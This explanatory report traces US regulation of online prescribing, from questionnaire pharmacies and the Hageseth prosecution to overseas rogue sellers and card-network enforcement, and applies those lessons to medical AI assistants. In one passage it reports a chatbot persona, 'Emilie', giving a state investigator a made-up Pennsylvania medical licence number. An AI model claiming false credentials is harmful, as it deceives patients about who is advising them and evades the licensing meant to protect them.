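# What the regulation of online pharmacies and telehealth suggests for medical AI assistants

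## Who regulates prescribing, and where AI assistants fit

An online pharmacy is a website that sells medicines and ships them to the buyer. Telehealth is care that a clinician gives remotely, by video, phone or written messages. Together they let a person get a prescription drug without meeting a doctor, and American regulators have had to deal with the results since the first online pharmacies opened in early 1999. Medical AI assistants now raise some of the same problems for the same regulators. The term covers any AI system that gives a person guidance on treatment, whether or not it can prescribe. It includes both a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash and a program that renews prescriptions.

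In the United States, the states oversee the people who prescribe and dispense drugs, the federal government oversees the products, and a separate set of federal rules covers drugs that people abuse. This division is older than the internet, and many of the difficulties with online prescribing arise at the boundaries between these areas of responsibility.

### The path of a prescription

Suppose a doctor in Ohio prescribes a man a common tablet for high blood pressure. The doctor needs a licence from Ohio's medical board. According to *Internet Pharmacies* (2000), a survey by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, state medical boards license doctors, grant them the power to prescribe, investigate complaints and punish breaches of the state's medical practice law. In most states, some other professionals, such as advanced practice nurses, can also prescribe.

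The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve the tablet before anyone could sell it. The FDA sets standards for the safety, effectiveness and manufacture of drugs, and it also regulates medical devices, including some software. It has traditionally left medical judgement to doctors. In July 1999 the agency testified to Congress that it did not generally regulate the practice of medicine or pharmacy.

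The man then takes his prescription to a pharmacy. A state pharmacy board licenses the pharmacist and the premises, and inspects them. By 2000, 40 states also required out-of-state pharmacies to obtain a licence or register before shipping drugs to residents.

Two more federal agencies may be involved. If the doctor had prescribed a drug with a potential for abuse, both doctor and pharmacy would have had to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). And if an advertisement's false claims had drawn the man to the clinic, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could have acted against the advertiser. In 2000, the FTC charged several online pharmacies and their operators with making false promotional claims, and the operators settled.

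States regulate prescribing, but federal law has one way to intervene. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a prescription drug that a pharmacy dispenses without a valid prescription counts as "misbranded", and the Justice Department can prosecute. Its power to do so therefore depends largely on what "valid" means.

### Controlled substances and valid prescriptions

The strictest definition applies to controlled substances, the drugs that federal law restricts because people can abuse them. The law sorts them into five schedules. DEA's *Drug Scheduling* describes them roughly as follows:

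| Schedule | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | No accepted medical use, high potential for abuse | Heroin |
| II | High potential for abuse, may lead to severe dependence | Oxycodone, a painkiller |
| III | Moderate to low potential for dependence | Testosterone |
| IV | Low potential for abuse, low risk of dependence | Xanax, for anxiety |
| V | Lowest potential for abuse | Lyrica, for nerve pain |

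Doctors cannot write ordinary prescriptions for Schedule I drugs, so Schedule II is the strictest class they ordinarily prescribe. Schedule II prescriptions cannot be refilled. Drugs can move between schedules. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved marijuana products, and those covered by a state medical marijuana licence, into Schedule III. Most medicines, including antibiotics and blood pressure tablets, are not in any schedule, and the DEA does not regulate them.

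Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if an "individual practitioner" writes it for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility", and one who knowingly fills a prescription that doesn't meet these requirements faces the same penalties as the person who wrote it.

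The rule does not define the usual course of practice in any detail, so prosecutors have looked to state law for a definition. GAO describes an early case that began with a DEA inquiry. A 34-count indictment in July 1999 alleged that a doctor in Maryland had supplied controlled substances to people around the world who asked for them over the internet. Maryland required doctors to examine patients before prescribing. Because this doctor had not done so, the authorities did not regard the prescriptions as legitimate and treated the breach of a state medical rule as a federal crime.

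For all other drugs, the states decide what a doctor must do before prescribing, and their rules differ. According to *Online Prescribing*, a survey of state law by the Center for Connected Health Policy, most states consider an online questionnaire alone insufficient to create the doctor-patient relationship that a prescription usually requires. Some also require a physical examination, and some of those accept one by video. Alabama lets the relationship begin without an in-person meeting, but generally requires one within the previous twelve months for a controlled substance. Federal law has had its own examination rule for controlled substances since 2008.

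### Care takes place where the patient is

If the Ohio doctor treats a patient in Kentucky by video, the law generally regards the doctor as practising in Kentucky. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, states this principle in *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022), a model policy for its members. The federation cannot discipline anyone, and its policy takes effect only where a board adopts it, as the Kentucky Board of Medical Licensure did.

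There are exceptions, most of them narrow. CCHP's *Cross-State Licensing* describes one in Alabama, where a doctor from another state needs no Alabama licence if the remote care there takes up fewer than ten days, or involves fewer than ten patients, in a calendar year. Clinicians who work for the Department of Veterans Affairs can treat its patients in any state. A DEA registration is federal, but it does not authorise a doctor to practise in another state, because it depends on a state licence and extends no further than that licence does. A company that wants to serve the whole country therefore needs clinicians with licences, or some other legal permission, in every state.

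The rule helps patients because they can complain to a board in their own state. It also means that one website may be subject to fifty boards.

### What an examination can and cannot show

Medical boards objected to online prescribing mainly because nobody had examined the patient. GAO found that this was the complaint boards received most often, and 39 of the 45 boards that answered its survey held that a doctor who prescribed based on an online questionnaire fell short of good medical practice under their state's law. The American Medical Association explained that an examination lets the doctor look for an underlying cause of the problem and judge which treatment suits it.

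Physical examination contributes less to diagnosis than one might expect. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003), a defence of bedside skills, cites a British study from 1975 in which the patient's history alone settled the diagnosis for 82.5% of 80 patients. The physical examination accounted for another 8.75%, and laboratory tests for the rest. *Clinical Skill* reports an American study from 1992 that put the examination's share at 12%. Doctors also miss signs that an examination can reveal. *FAMULATUR PLUS*, a paper on teaching examination skills, mentions research in which only 37% of physicians detected a narrowed mitral valve, a heart defect that a stethoscope can pick up.

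Newer studies compare video consultations with in-person visits. *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* found that the two led to the same diagnosis in 86.9% of 2,393 cases at the Mayo Clinic in the spring of 2020. The figure was 81.3% in primary care, which is probably closest to what people bring to a chatbot. *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* found lower agreement among acutely ill children in rural Catalonia, at 129 of 165 cases (78%), and left out 35 more cases for lack of data. Remote consultations therefore get most diagnoses right, but they get too many wrong to ignore.

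These figures leave out a benefit of examinations that matters for prescribing. An examination establishes facts without relying on the patient's word, such as weight, blood pressure, and whether the person exists and is an adult. Patients in the diagnostic studies mostly wanted to know what was wrong with them, but someone who visits a website for a particular drug has a motive to give whatever answers lead to a prescription. A research letter in the medical journal JAMA, which the Partnership for Safe Medicines (2026) summarised in *Researchers find telehealth platforms prioritize "quick prescriptions over comprehensive care"*, followed a simulated patient through websites that offer weight-loss drugs. Every site used a questionnaire, and 91.8% issued a prescription. The simulated patient qualified for the drugs, so the result does not show that the sites would have prescribed to someone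 who did not, but it does show how far a person can still get on self-reported facts.

An examination requirement also suited the regulators because a board can prove that a doctor never saw the patient much more easily than it can prove poor judgement, which requires records and expert witnesses. But the requirement doesn't distinguish careful remote doctors from careless ones.

By 2022 the FSMB had adopted a looser standard. Its model policy allows the relationship between doctor and patient to begin remotely, even through written messages, provided the care is as good as it would have been in person. If a doctor in a clinic would need to examine the patient, a remote doctor must use images, live video or another substitute. The policy does not allow prescribing from a static questionnaire alone, and it allows "adaptive" questionnaires only if the doctor can ask follow-up questions. AI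 assistants fit this standard awkwardly. They can ask follow-up questions, which a static form cannot, but under the policy no proper relationship exists when the patient may not know who the doctor is, and some assistants involve no doctor at all.

### Three things an assistant may do

Which regulator has a claim over an AI assistant depends largely on what the assistant does.

An AI assistant may give general information, such as the common side effects of a blood pressure drug, as a leaflet does. Medical boards and the DEA have no obvious role in that case. Consumer protection law still applies if the company misleads its users, so the FTC and state attorneys general could act.

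An AI assistant may recommend treatment for a particular person, naming a drug and a dose based on the person's age and kidney function. A human who does this for patients is practising medicine, and doing so without a licence is an offence. A state medical board might therefore treat the assistant's maker as an unlicensed practitioner, while the FDA might treat the software as a medical device. Neither claim is straightforward. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over a chatbot persona, "Emilie", that gave a state investigator a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The board relied on the false credentials and did not argue that the advice was wrong. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen discuss the suit in *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). They expect few cases to be so easy, since companies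 have every reason to stop their chatbots from claiming credentials. A chatbot that claims no title but still gives the advice is a harder case, because the law has no clear line at which a conversation becomes the practice of medicine.

Finally, an AI assistant may issue or renew a prescription. Almost every regulator can claim authority over this. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains, and Utah had to waive some of its own laws before an AI system could renew prescriptions there. A pharmacist has to judge whether the order is valid. For controlled substances, the federal rule's term "individual practitioner" seems to exclude software. According to Elite Learning's *Colorado Physician Ebook Continuing Education*, a course for doctors, an assistant or secretary may currently prepare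 the prescription for signature, but the practitioner must personally decide that it has a legitimate medical purpose. Software could presumably prepare prescriptions for signature too.

When a doctor uses AI and signs the result, responsibility is fairly clear. Guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), reported by Law360, holds the doctor responsible even if a hospital supplied the tool. Responsibility is unsettled when an AI assistant acts without a doctor. In May 2026, the FSMB set up a group to study the matter (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). *House Study Bill 766*, a proposal before the Iowa Legislature, would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license AI providers much as other boards license people.

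### Why online prescribing is a useful comparison

Like the online prescriber of 1999, an AI assistant deals with patients only remotely, relies on what they choose to report, and can serve people in every state from a single address. It is also cheap to run, though the resemblance is weaker on price. Many chatbots answer questions for free, whereas the websites that GAO studied charged $35 to $85 for a doctor's review of a questionnaire. One study from the time found that an online prescription cost 40% more than one from a local doctor in a managed care plan.

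AI assistants differ from online pharmacies in an important way. An online pharmacy had to deliver a physical product, so someone had to make the drug, ship it and take the payment, which gave authorities several points at which to intervene. An assistant may only give advice. If it tells a person to stop taking a medicine, or to double the dose of one they already have, no pharmacist sees an order and no parcel crosses a border. The precedents are therefore most useful for assistants that prescribe, and need more care when applied to those that only advise.

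Three questions help sort the record since 1999. One is who could stop a harmful service. In GAO's survey, about 74% of state pharmacy boards reported serious problems determining where an online pharmacy was physically located, and some pharmacies were behind as many as 18 websites each. A large AI company is much easier to find, but a small operator running a freely available model may not be.

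A regulator can know exactly who is responsible and still lack jurisdiction, or legal power, over them. When a state won in court against an online pharmacy in 2000, the order protected only that state's residents. To close the business nationwide, the attorney general of every state would have had to sue.

Prescribing rules also affect whether patients can get the care they need. A requirement to see a doctor in person may prevent a dangerous prescription, but it may also leave someone who lives far from a clinic without treatment. Allowing remote treatment does not fully solve that problem. The FSMB noted in 2022 that counties with lower incomes and poorer broadband used telehealth far less than others, even after its rapid growth during the pandemic.

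## Prescribing by online questionnaire, 1999 to 2009

Around 2000, websites that prescribed from a questionnaire mostly sold what GAO called "lifestyle" drugs, for impotence, hair loss, allergies and excess weight. The customer filled in a form, a doctor who had never met the customer approved it, and a pharmacy mailed the drugs. Most medical boards disapproved of this, but they had trouble finding the doctors and more trouble punishing those who worked in other states.

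### From the order form to the parcel

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2000) describes one such seller, a family business in Nevada with six websites. The FTC alleged that it had sold prescription drugs online since at least May 1998, some months before the date GAO gives for the first internet pharmacies.

A customer picked a drug, such as Viagra, from a list and then followed one of two links. The link for first orders led to a form for billing details, a shipping address and a medical history. The refill link led to a form for only shipping and payment details, so a man who had developed a heart condition since his first order had no place to mention it.

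The sites charged $75 for a "consultation" and advertised a full-service clinic with its own doctors and pharmacy, which the FTC said did not exist. One doctor in another state reviewed the forms. He earned $10 for each of the first 50 forms he approved in a week, $7.50 for each further approval, and nothing for rejections. He sent back a list of names with ticks, an outside pharmacy filled the approved orders, and the company mailed them. If he approved 100 new customers in a week, the company collected $7,500 in consultation fees and paid him $875.

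The settlement the FTC announced in 2000 required the operators to stop making the false claims and to disclose their real medical and pharmaceutical arrangements. In 1999 the FTC had warned Congress that its authority was limited and might not cover all the problems with online pharmacies. It could act against a company that invented a clinic, but it would have had much weaker grounds against a site that honestly described its one distant doctor.

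Some sites asked their customers for more assurances. ConfiMed, run by a doctor in Washington State, took buyers through several pages before selling them Viagra. LSU Law Center's *Illegal Telemedicine Drug Sale Not Deceptive Trade Practice*, a summary of the later court case, describes a waiver that released the service from all liability. The buyer also had to agree that he was over 21, had read about the side effects, and had recently had a complete physical examination and laboratory tests. Another page warned men who took nitrates, a type of heart medicine, not to take Viagra. ConfiMed thus recognised that an examination mattered, but it accepted the customer's word that he had had one.

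Other sites didn't even leave the answers to the customer. GAO found that some had already ticked the "correct" boxes on the form.

### What GAO found

GAO compiled its list of online pharmacies from its own web searches and from lists by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy and the staff of a House committee. It added more from an FDA list in April 2000. It excluded 95 sites that only referred customers to a seller. It sorted the remaining 190, which sold prescription drugs directly, by what they required of a customer.

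| What the site required | Sites | Gave an address or telephone number | Demanded a liability waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prescription from the customer's doctor | 111 | 108 | 0 |
| An online questionnaire | 54 | 31 | 45 |
| Neither | 25 | 14 | 18 |

The true total was probably higher. Federal officials estimated that 200 to 400 businesses were selling prescription drugs online in mid-1999, and sites often closed and reopened under other names.

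Only one of the 54 questionnaire sites named its doctor. GAO tried to contact the 45 that were not overseas, but only nine told it where they held licences. GAO checked with state boards and found that six of the nine lacked a licence in at least one state where they claimed to have one. The same was true of 22 of the 64 conventional online pharmacies that GAO checked, though conventional pharmacies were far easier to reach.

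GAO also surveyed the state boards in December 1999. Of 62 medical boards, 45 replied, and 20 of those had received complaints about internet prescribing in the year before the survey. Although 39 of the 45 considered questionnaire prescribing substandard, boards in only eight states had acted against a doctor, with penalties ranging from fines and reprimands to licence suspension.

Part of the explanation is that about 55% of the boards that replied had difficulty establishing who and where the prescribers were. A board that did identify a doctor in another state could do little, because its main sanctions apply only to its own licence holders. There was also no formal procedure for enforcing a subpoena (an order to hand over evidence) across state lines. Pharmacy boards had the same difficulty. Twelve reported taking action against online pharmacies, but they did so by referring cases to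 other authorities.

### Why one state's victory was not enough

State attorneys general had a stronger tool, because they could sue people who held no licence in their state. Kansas filed the first of these suits in February 1999. Stovall (2000), in *Prepared Testimony of Carla J. Stovall Kansas Attorney General*, told Congress that six states had since brought 18. They argued that anyone who prescribes or sells drugs to a person in Kansas, for example, is operating in Kansas and must follow its laws.

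Kansas gathered evidence through a sting in which investigators had a 16-year-old boy order Viagra and Meridia, a diet drug, with his mother's credit card. Three companies sold to him, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. States Target Illegal Online Pharmacies*. Stovall testified that the boy had entered his true date of birth, which would mean that some doctors had not read the forms carefully. But the trial court in the ConfiMed case found that a minor had to falsify the form to buy from that site. If the boy did so, ConfiMed had no way of noticing. Missouri similarly complained in its own suit that the defendants never tried to confirm anything customers wrote, according to the Internet Library's summary.

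The suits led at least 18 online pharmacies, by GAO's count, to stop selling to residents of the six states, most of them voluntarily. But because each court order applied in only one state, a company could stop selling there and continue in the rest of the country. Other states filed five cases against some of the defendants that Kansas had already sued. Stovall complained that this duplication drained the states' resources, and that the states had to get past shell companies and addresses that turned out to be mail drops.

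Kansas achieved more in one case by turning to a doctor's home state. The Kansas attorney general's office contacted its counterpart in Washington State about a doctor there who had prescribed Viagra to the 16-year-old. Washington suspended his licence, so he could not prescribe online to anyone while the case was pending. A Kansas injunction could not have done that. But this method works only if the home state is willing to act and someone can identify the doctor.

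Kansas had less success when it sought money. It won an order that barred ConfiMed and its doctor from prescribing to Kansans, then asked for civil penalties, arguing that the sales had also been "unconscionable" under its consumer protection law. The state lost in the Kansas Supreme Court in January 2002, nearly three years after its first suit (*State ex rel. Stovall v. Confimed.com, L.L.C.*). The sales were illegal, but that did not make them deceptive. As the LSU Law Center explains, the trial court had found that the site's information was correct and that customers received the drug they ordered at the stated price. The site also stated in a specific disclaimer that the online evaluation was no substitute for a proper examination.

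States objected to more than the lack of a licence. California Healthline's *Online Pharmacies* reports that Texas sued two out-of-state pharmacies that held Texas licences, after an investigator obtained Viagra from both by answering questions about her medical history.

GAO suggested that Congress require any pharmacy that ships to another state to publish its name, address, telephone number, owners and licences on its website. Where state law allowed online prescribing, the site would also have to give similar details for each doctor. These disclosures would have helped investigators find the owners and doctors, but would not have extended the reach of a state court's order.

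The attorneys general asked for the power to seek nationwide injunctions in federal court, which they already had against fraudulent telemarketers. An injunction won by one state would protect people in every state, and other states could still sue for penalties and refunds. The FTC urged GAO to endorse the idea, but GAO replied that assessing it was outside the scope of its study. *States present cyberlaw wish list to stop rogue sites* (2001), in Drug Topics, reported that the attorneys general were still circulating draft legislation among themselves in March 2001. The federal examination rule of 2008 still left out Viagra and most antidepressants because they are not controlled substances.

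### The prosecution of Christian Hageseth

California tried criminal law. In June 2005 John McKay, a 19-year-old student at Stanford University, ordered fluoxetine, the generic form of the antidepressant Prozac, from a website. The California Court of Appeal's *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007) traces the order:

1. McKay, in San Mateo County, California, completed a questionnaire on a site outside the United States.
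2. The site forwarded it to JRB Health Solutions, a company with headquarters in Florida and a server in Texas.
3. JRB sent it to Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Fort Collins, Colorado, who approved the request and returned a prescription to the Texas server.
4. JRB passed the prescription to a pharmacy in Biloxi, Mississippi, which mailed the drug to McKay.

McKay had given a California address, reported moderate depression and attention deficit, and said he was not suicidal. He and Hageseth never communicated. About two months later, McKay died by suicide. *Doctor gets jail time for online, out-of-state prescribing* (American Medical News, 2009) reported that, according to Hageseth's lawyer, a federal court had found that the drug played no part in the death and had dismissed a civil suit by McKay's parents.

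Hageseth later told the San Mateo Daily Journal that he reviewed about 45 questionnaires a day at home and earned roughly $58,000 that year. He admitted that he had no way to tell whether a patient was lying. He also said that he approved only renewals and that McKay had claimed to have taken fluoxetine before. But according to the court's record of the questionnaire, McKay said he had never taken it.

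He was not a typical remote doctor, because his Colorado licence covered only research and independent medical examinations, according to the California medical board's investigation. In May 2006 prosecutors charged him with practising medicine in California without a California licence, which is a felony. They called the limits on his Colorado licence immaterial to that charge.

California also had a law specifically against prescribing online without an examination. Its penalties, up to $25,000 per violation, applied only to California residents. For doctors elsewhere, the law only required the authorities to report them to their own licensing boards. Hageseth argued that the legislature had intended reporting to be the only remedy against out-of-state doctors, but the court disagreed.

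He argued mainly that he had done nothing in California, because he had written the prescription in Colorado and what the Mississippi pharmacy did with it was a separate act. The court answered with a principle that the US Supreme Court had stated in 1911, in a case about an Illinois man accused of defrauding the state of Michigan. A state may punish someone for an act committed elsewhere if they intended it to cause harm inside the state and it did. A California statute from 1872 applies much the same idea to crimes that start outside the state and are completed within it.

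The court then had to decide where unlicensed practice is completed. The offence is treating people in California without a licence, and the law exists to protect them from doctors the state has not vetted. So the crime was complete when Hageseth wrote the prescription, knowing that the patient was in California and that the drug would go there. Prosecutors did not have to show that fluoxetine had harmed McKay. The companies in between made no difference, and the court had little doubt that California could have prosecuted if Hageseth had used letters or a fax machine.

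Hageseth also raised practical objections. He argued that doctors had no fair warning that such conduct was a crime. The court dismissed this because every doctor knows that prescribing requires a licence. He also argued that prosecutions like his would not deter others. The court took this more seriously, because online prescribers usually concealed their names and locations, but it noted that investigators sometimes found them anyway and that websites could already filter users by location. Finally, he said the ruling would discourage useful remote care. The court pointed out that California law expressly allowed telemedicine and let doctors from other states consult with a California doctor who remained in charge.

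The ruling decided only that California could try him, and no trial took place. Hageseth, who had just had heart surgery, pleaded no contest in February 2009, and his lawyer told Palo Alto Online that he could not continue the litigation. In April a judge sentenced him to nine months in jail and three years' probation, according to The Almanac's *Doctor sentenced for Internet prescription* (2009), and allowed him to serve the jail term in Colorado if the authorities there agreed. He also had to repay the medical board $4,000. Convicting him had taken almost four years, even though the authorities had identified him early on.

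### Fifty states' criminal law

On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor David Post objected to the 2007 ruling. He accepted that the court had probably applied the traditional principle correctly, but thought the principle made no sense on a network where every act has effects everywhere at once. He argued that following it consistently would subject everyone to everyone else's criminal law. Hageseth's lawyer made a narrower version of this argument, predicting that nobody would dare to practise telemedicine without fifty licences.

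Post's objection is strongest for someone who publishes to the whole world without knowing who is reading. It is weaker for Hageseth, who had a California address for the order and could have refused it. Still, needing fifty licences is a real burden for a doctor who wants to treat patients nationally.

Another contributor, Orin Kerr, replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cyberspace Jurisdiction and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the Constitution already supplies a limit through the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that restricts state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. Hageseth had not relied on the doctrine, so the court did not decide whether it would have helped him.

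Post (2023) continues the argument in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, answering the scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, who think that a state should generally be able to regulate a website if the site can cheaply and reliably tell where its users are. Post replies that locating users is easy compared with working out what thousands of state and local laws require. That burden is smaller for prescribing than for most online businesses, since every state requires a medical licence, but it grows once a doctor has to know which states also require an examination, and of what kind.

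### When a patient could not sue at home

California's courts had been more cautious in a civil case. In *Prince v. Urban* (1996), the California Court of Appeal held that Traci Prince, a Californian with severe migraines, could not sue her Illinois doctors for malpractice in California. Her doctors at home had referred her to a headache clinic in Chicago, where she stayed for about two weeks in 1991. She went home with a 30-day prescription, and the Illinois doctors then advised her by telephone at $10 a call and arranged refills, some directly with a California pharmacy. She became confused, hallucinated and eventually entered a hospital for detoxification.

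The majority called the case close. In a civil suit, a court must decide whether the defendant deliberately did enough in the state to make it fair to sue him there. The judges reasoned that the doctors had directed their services at a patient who came to them, and that where she lived was incidental. They added that specialist treatment needs follow-up, and that specialists might stop calling patients at home if every call exposed them to a lawsuit in the patient's state. The majority held that California's interest in its residents' access to care outweighed its interest in protecting them from out-of-state doctors.

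The dissenting judge thought this fear was exaggerated. The doctors had billed for new advice while Prince was in California, and the judge argued that the ruling would also protect quacks who attracted desperate patients and kept treating them by telephone. In the judge's view, courts could send most ordinary cases back to the doctor's state and keep the few that mattered.

Oddly, the two decisions together seem to let California jail a distant doctor whom its residents cannot sue at home. The Hageseth court said in 2007 that the civil test did not apply to whether a state could prosecute an individual. But the facts were also very different. Prince had travelled to Chicago, and the majority in her case distinguished relationships that were "mail-order" from the start, for which another court had allowed a suit in the patient's state. The Hageseth court said that it was not addressing doctors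 who treat a visiting Californian and write a prescription to take home. A doctor who has met the patient in person therefore faces less legal risk in both kinds of case.

Hageseth defended his work as a way to reach people who were uninsured or lived far from a doctor. He mentioned a woman in rural Alabama who had thanked him for her mother's depression medicine. He may well have helped some people, but his evidence was a few letters, and he did not examine or talk to patients to find out which of them were at risk. By the time of his conviction, he was advising other doctors not to prescribe online until there were federal guidelines.

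Like Hageseth, a medical AI assistant usually cannot check what a person types, including a statement that the person is not suicidal. The ConfiMed case suggests that an accurate disclaimer could help an assistant's maker defend against a consumer protection claim, but would not make unlicensed prescribing legal. If states again had to act one at a time, a harmful assistant could remain available in most of the country for years. If no doctor were involved, there would also be no home-state licence to suspend.

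## Overseas pharmacies and the companies that served them

Kansas could ask Washington State to suspend a doctor's licence, but a foreign website that sold drugs without a prescription had no American licence to lose, and often no doctor. In February 2014, GAO told Congress that most rogue internet pharmacies, which sell prescription drugs without a valid prescription or the required licences, operated from abroad. American authorities prosecuted a few operators and helped take down thousands of websites, but the trade hardly shrank. Pressure on the banks, search engines and shippers that the sellers relied on did more damage to the trade.

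### One order, five countries

On 27 October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. *Click Trajectories*, a paper by the computer scientists Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traces a purchase made through the email's link. The link led to a storefront called Pharmacy Express, part of a sales organisation based in Russia. The site had a Russian domain name and used servers in China and Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and ten days later a padded envelope arrived from Chennai in India.

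GAO used the same operation to show Congress why such sellers were hard to investigate. An American agency would have needed help from five governments to collect evidence on every part of it. Officials told GAO that sellers deliberately chose countries that could not or would not cooperate, and that even willing authorities were often slow. Meanwhile, an operator could create or delete a website in minutes.

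Federal prosecutors also had reasons to decline these cases. The obvious charges, misbranding and counterfeiting under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, were hard to prove and carried at most three years in prison. Smuggling, fraud and money laundering carried far longer sentences and were often easier to prove. But any of these cases could require undercover purchases and computer forensics, and the Justice Department saved its resources for crimes above a certain size.

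Even a successful prosecution might achieve little. In one case, two men ran a group of pharmacy websites from Israel, with customer service in the Philippines, banking in Cyprus and the Seychelles, and drugs from China and India. Three federal agencies investigated, with help from Israel and Hong Kong, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs were not genuine. The men pleaded guilty in April 2012. One went to prison for ten months and the other received a year's probation. Together they paid $45,000 in fines and forfeited $65,000 and their domain names.

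Taking down websites was quicker. Since 2008 INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has coordinated Operation Pangea, an annual campaign against illegal online medicine sales. During the 2013 campaign the FDA acted against 1,677 websites. That was equivalent to less than 5% of the more than 36,000 active rogue sites counted the following February by LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. FDA officials said the action mainly disrupted the pharmacies, because they often reopened, and others whom GAO interviewed compared the work to whack-a-mole.

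Customs officers seized more than 14,000 illegal shipments of prescription drugs at the border in three years, but the FDA said the volume of international mail made it hard to stop all such shipments. State boards had even less reach and, according to GAO's 2013 report, concentrated on licensed in-state businesses that filled orders for rogue sites.

The trade was less scattered than the figure of 36,000 makes it look, because that figure counts websites and a single operation could run thousands of them. If many storefronts shared the same few suppliers or banks, authorities might achieve more by pursuing those companies than by pursuing individual websites.

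### The banks behind the websites

An online purchase with a Visa or Mastercard involves five parties: the customer, the seller, a bank for each of them, and the card network that connects the banks. The payment goes through in four steps:

1. The customer types a card number into the seller's website.
2. The seller sends the number and the price to its own bank, known as the acquiring bank.
3. The acquiring bank uses the card network to ask the customer's bank, known as the issuing bank, to approve the payment.
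4. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and transfers it to the acquiring bank later, typically within about a day.

The seller cannot take cards without an acquiring bank, which has to cover the loss if customers dispute their payments and the seller has vanished. Many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies altogether. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) found in *Priceless* that firms willing to serve such high-risk sellers might charge 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop could pay under 2%. These firms also commonly held back a tenth of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days as security. Sellers accepted these terms because they had little choice; at one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through card networks.

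Levchenko and colleagues found that few banks were involved. They collected almost a billion links from spam emails sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. These sites belonged to 45 sales organisations, which paid outside advertisers a commission. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, and their card issuer told them which bank had handled each of the 76 approved payments.

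Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam. This percentage reflects how much each seller advertised, so the banks' share of sales may have been different. The researchers also assumed that each organisation used the same bank for all its sites, which their purchases mostly confirmed. They continued buying for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

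Domain names were much easier to replace. About 900 companies, called registrars, could issue the most common types, and many names cost less than a dollar each in bulk.

Losing a bank account costs an online pharmacy far more than losing a domain name. Suppose a pharmacy takes $1 million a month by card, and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days as a security deposit. After six months the bank is holding about $600,000. If it closes the account and keeps the deposit, the pharmacy loses that money, plus roughly $700,000 in sales if it goes three weeks without card payments. If a registrar suspends the pharmacy's domain name, the pharmacy buys another for a dollar and is back within minutes. Registrars would have to suspend 600,000 names to match the lost deposit alone. McCoy and colleagues put many actual deposits above $1 million.

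### What happened when the accounts closed

By 2011 brand owners, card networks and the White House had agreed on a way to use this weakness. A brand owner would buy a suspect product, and the card network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to act against the seller or pay a fine. In June 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required any bank that signed up new ones to have at least $100 million in capital. Mastercard had similar rules on illegal sales.

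McCoy and colleagues were already placing test orders, so they could observe the results. Over about two years, they made 676 attempts to buy from 25 organisations that sold drugs and 15 that sold pirated software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints, and in nearly all cases the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

Accounts also closed for other reasons, which allowed a comparison. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a seller after one of its accounts closed.

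| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| Failed, as did all later ones | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

The complaints nearly ended card sales of software. One large manufacturer pursued every organisation in the business and complained again whenever a new account appeared, so banks had no reason to take them on. In late November 2011 one organisation told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum predicted the end of the trade, and a week later reported that all the other organisations had closed too.

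Drug sellers fared better. Complaints usually forced them to find another bank, which was expensive, but the table shows no sign that complaints made them more likely to stop selling. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to less thorough complaints and a larger, more profitable market. The numbers are small and the brand owners chose their targets, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. It still suggests that occasional complaints mostly raise a seller's costs, and that closing a whole market requires someone willing to pursue every seller repeatedly.

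In the software case, the complainant was a company protecting its own sales. The complaints process was based on trademarks and did not require anyone to show that a patient had been harmed.

### Google, UPS and FedEx

Prosecutors also went after intermediaries directly, including Google. A man wanted for an unrelated fraud fled to Mexico, where he advertised illegal drug sales through Google. After his capture, he told investigators how he had done it, and they set up their own websites to test whether Google would accept similar advertisements.

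In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for running advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that sold prescription drugs to Americans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, the company had known since 2003 that it was generally illegal for pharmacies to ship prescription drugs from Canada to the United States. It blocked advertisements from pharmacies in other countries but continued to accept Canadian ones, and its staff helped some of those advertisers improve their campaigns. The forfeiture was more than Google had earned from the advertisements because it also covered the pharmacies' revenue from American customers.

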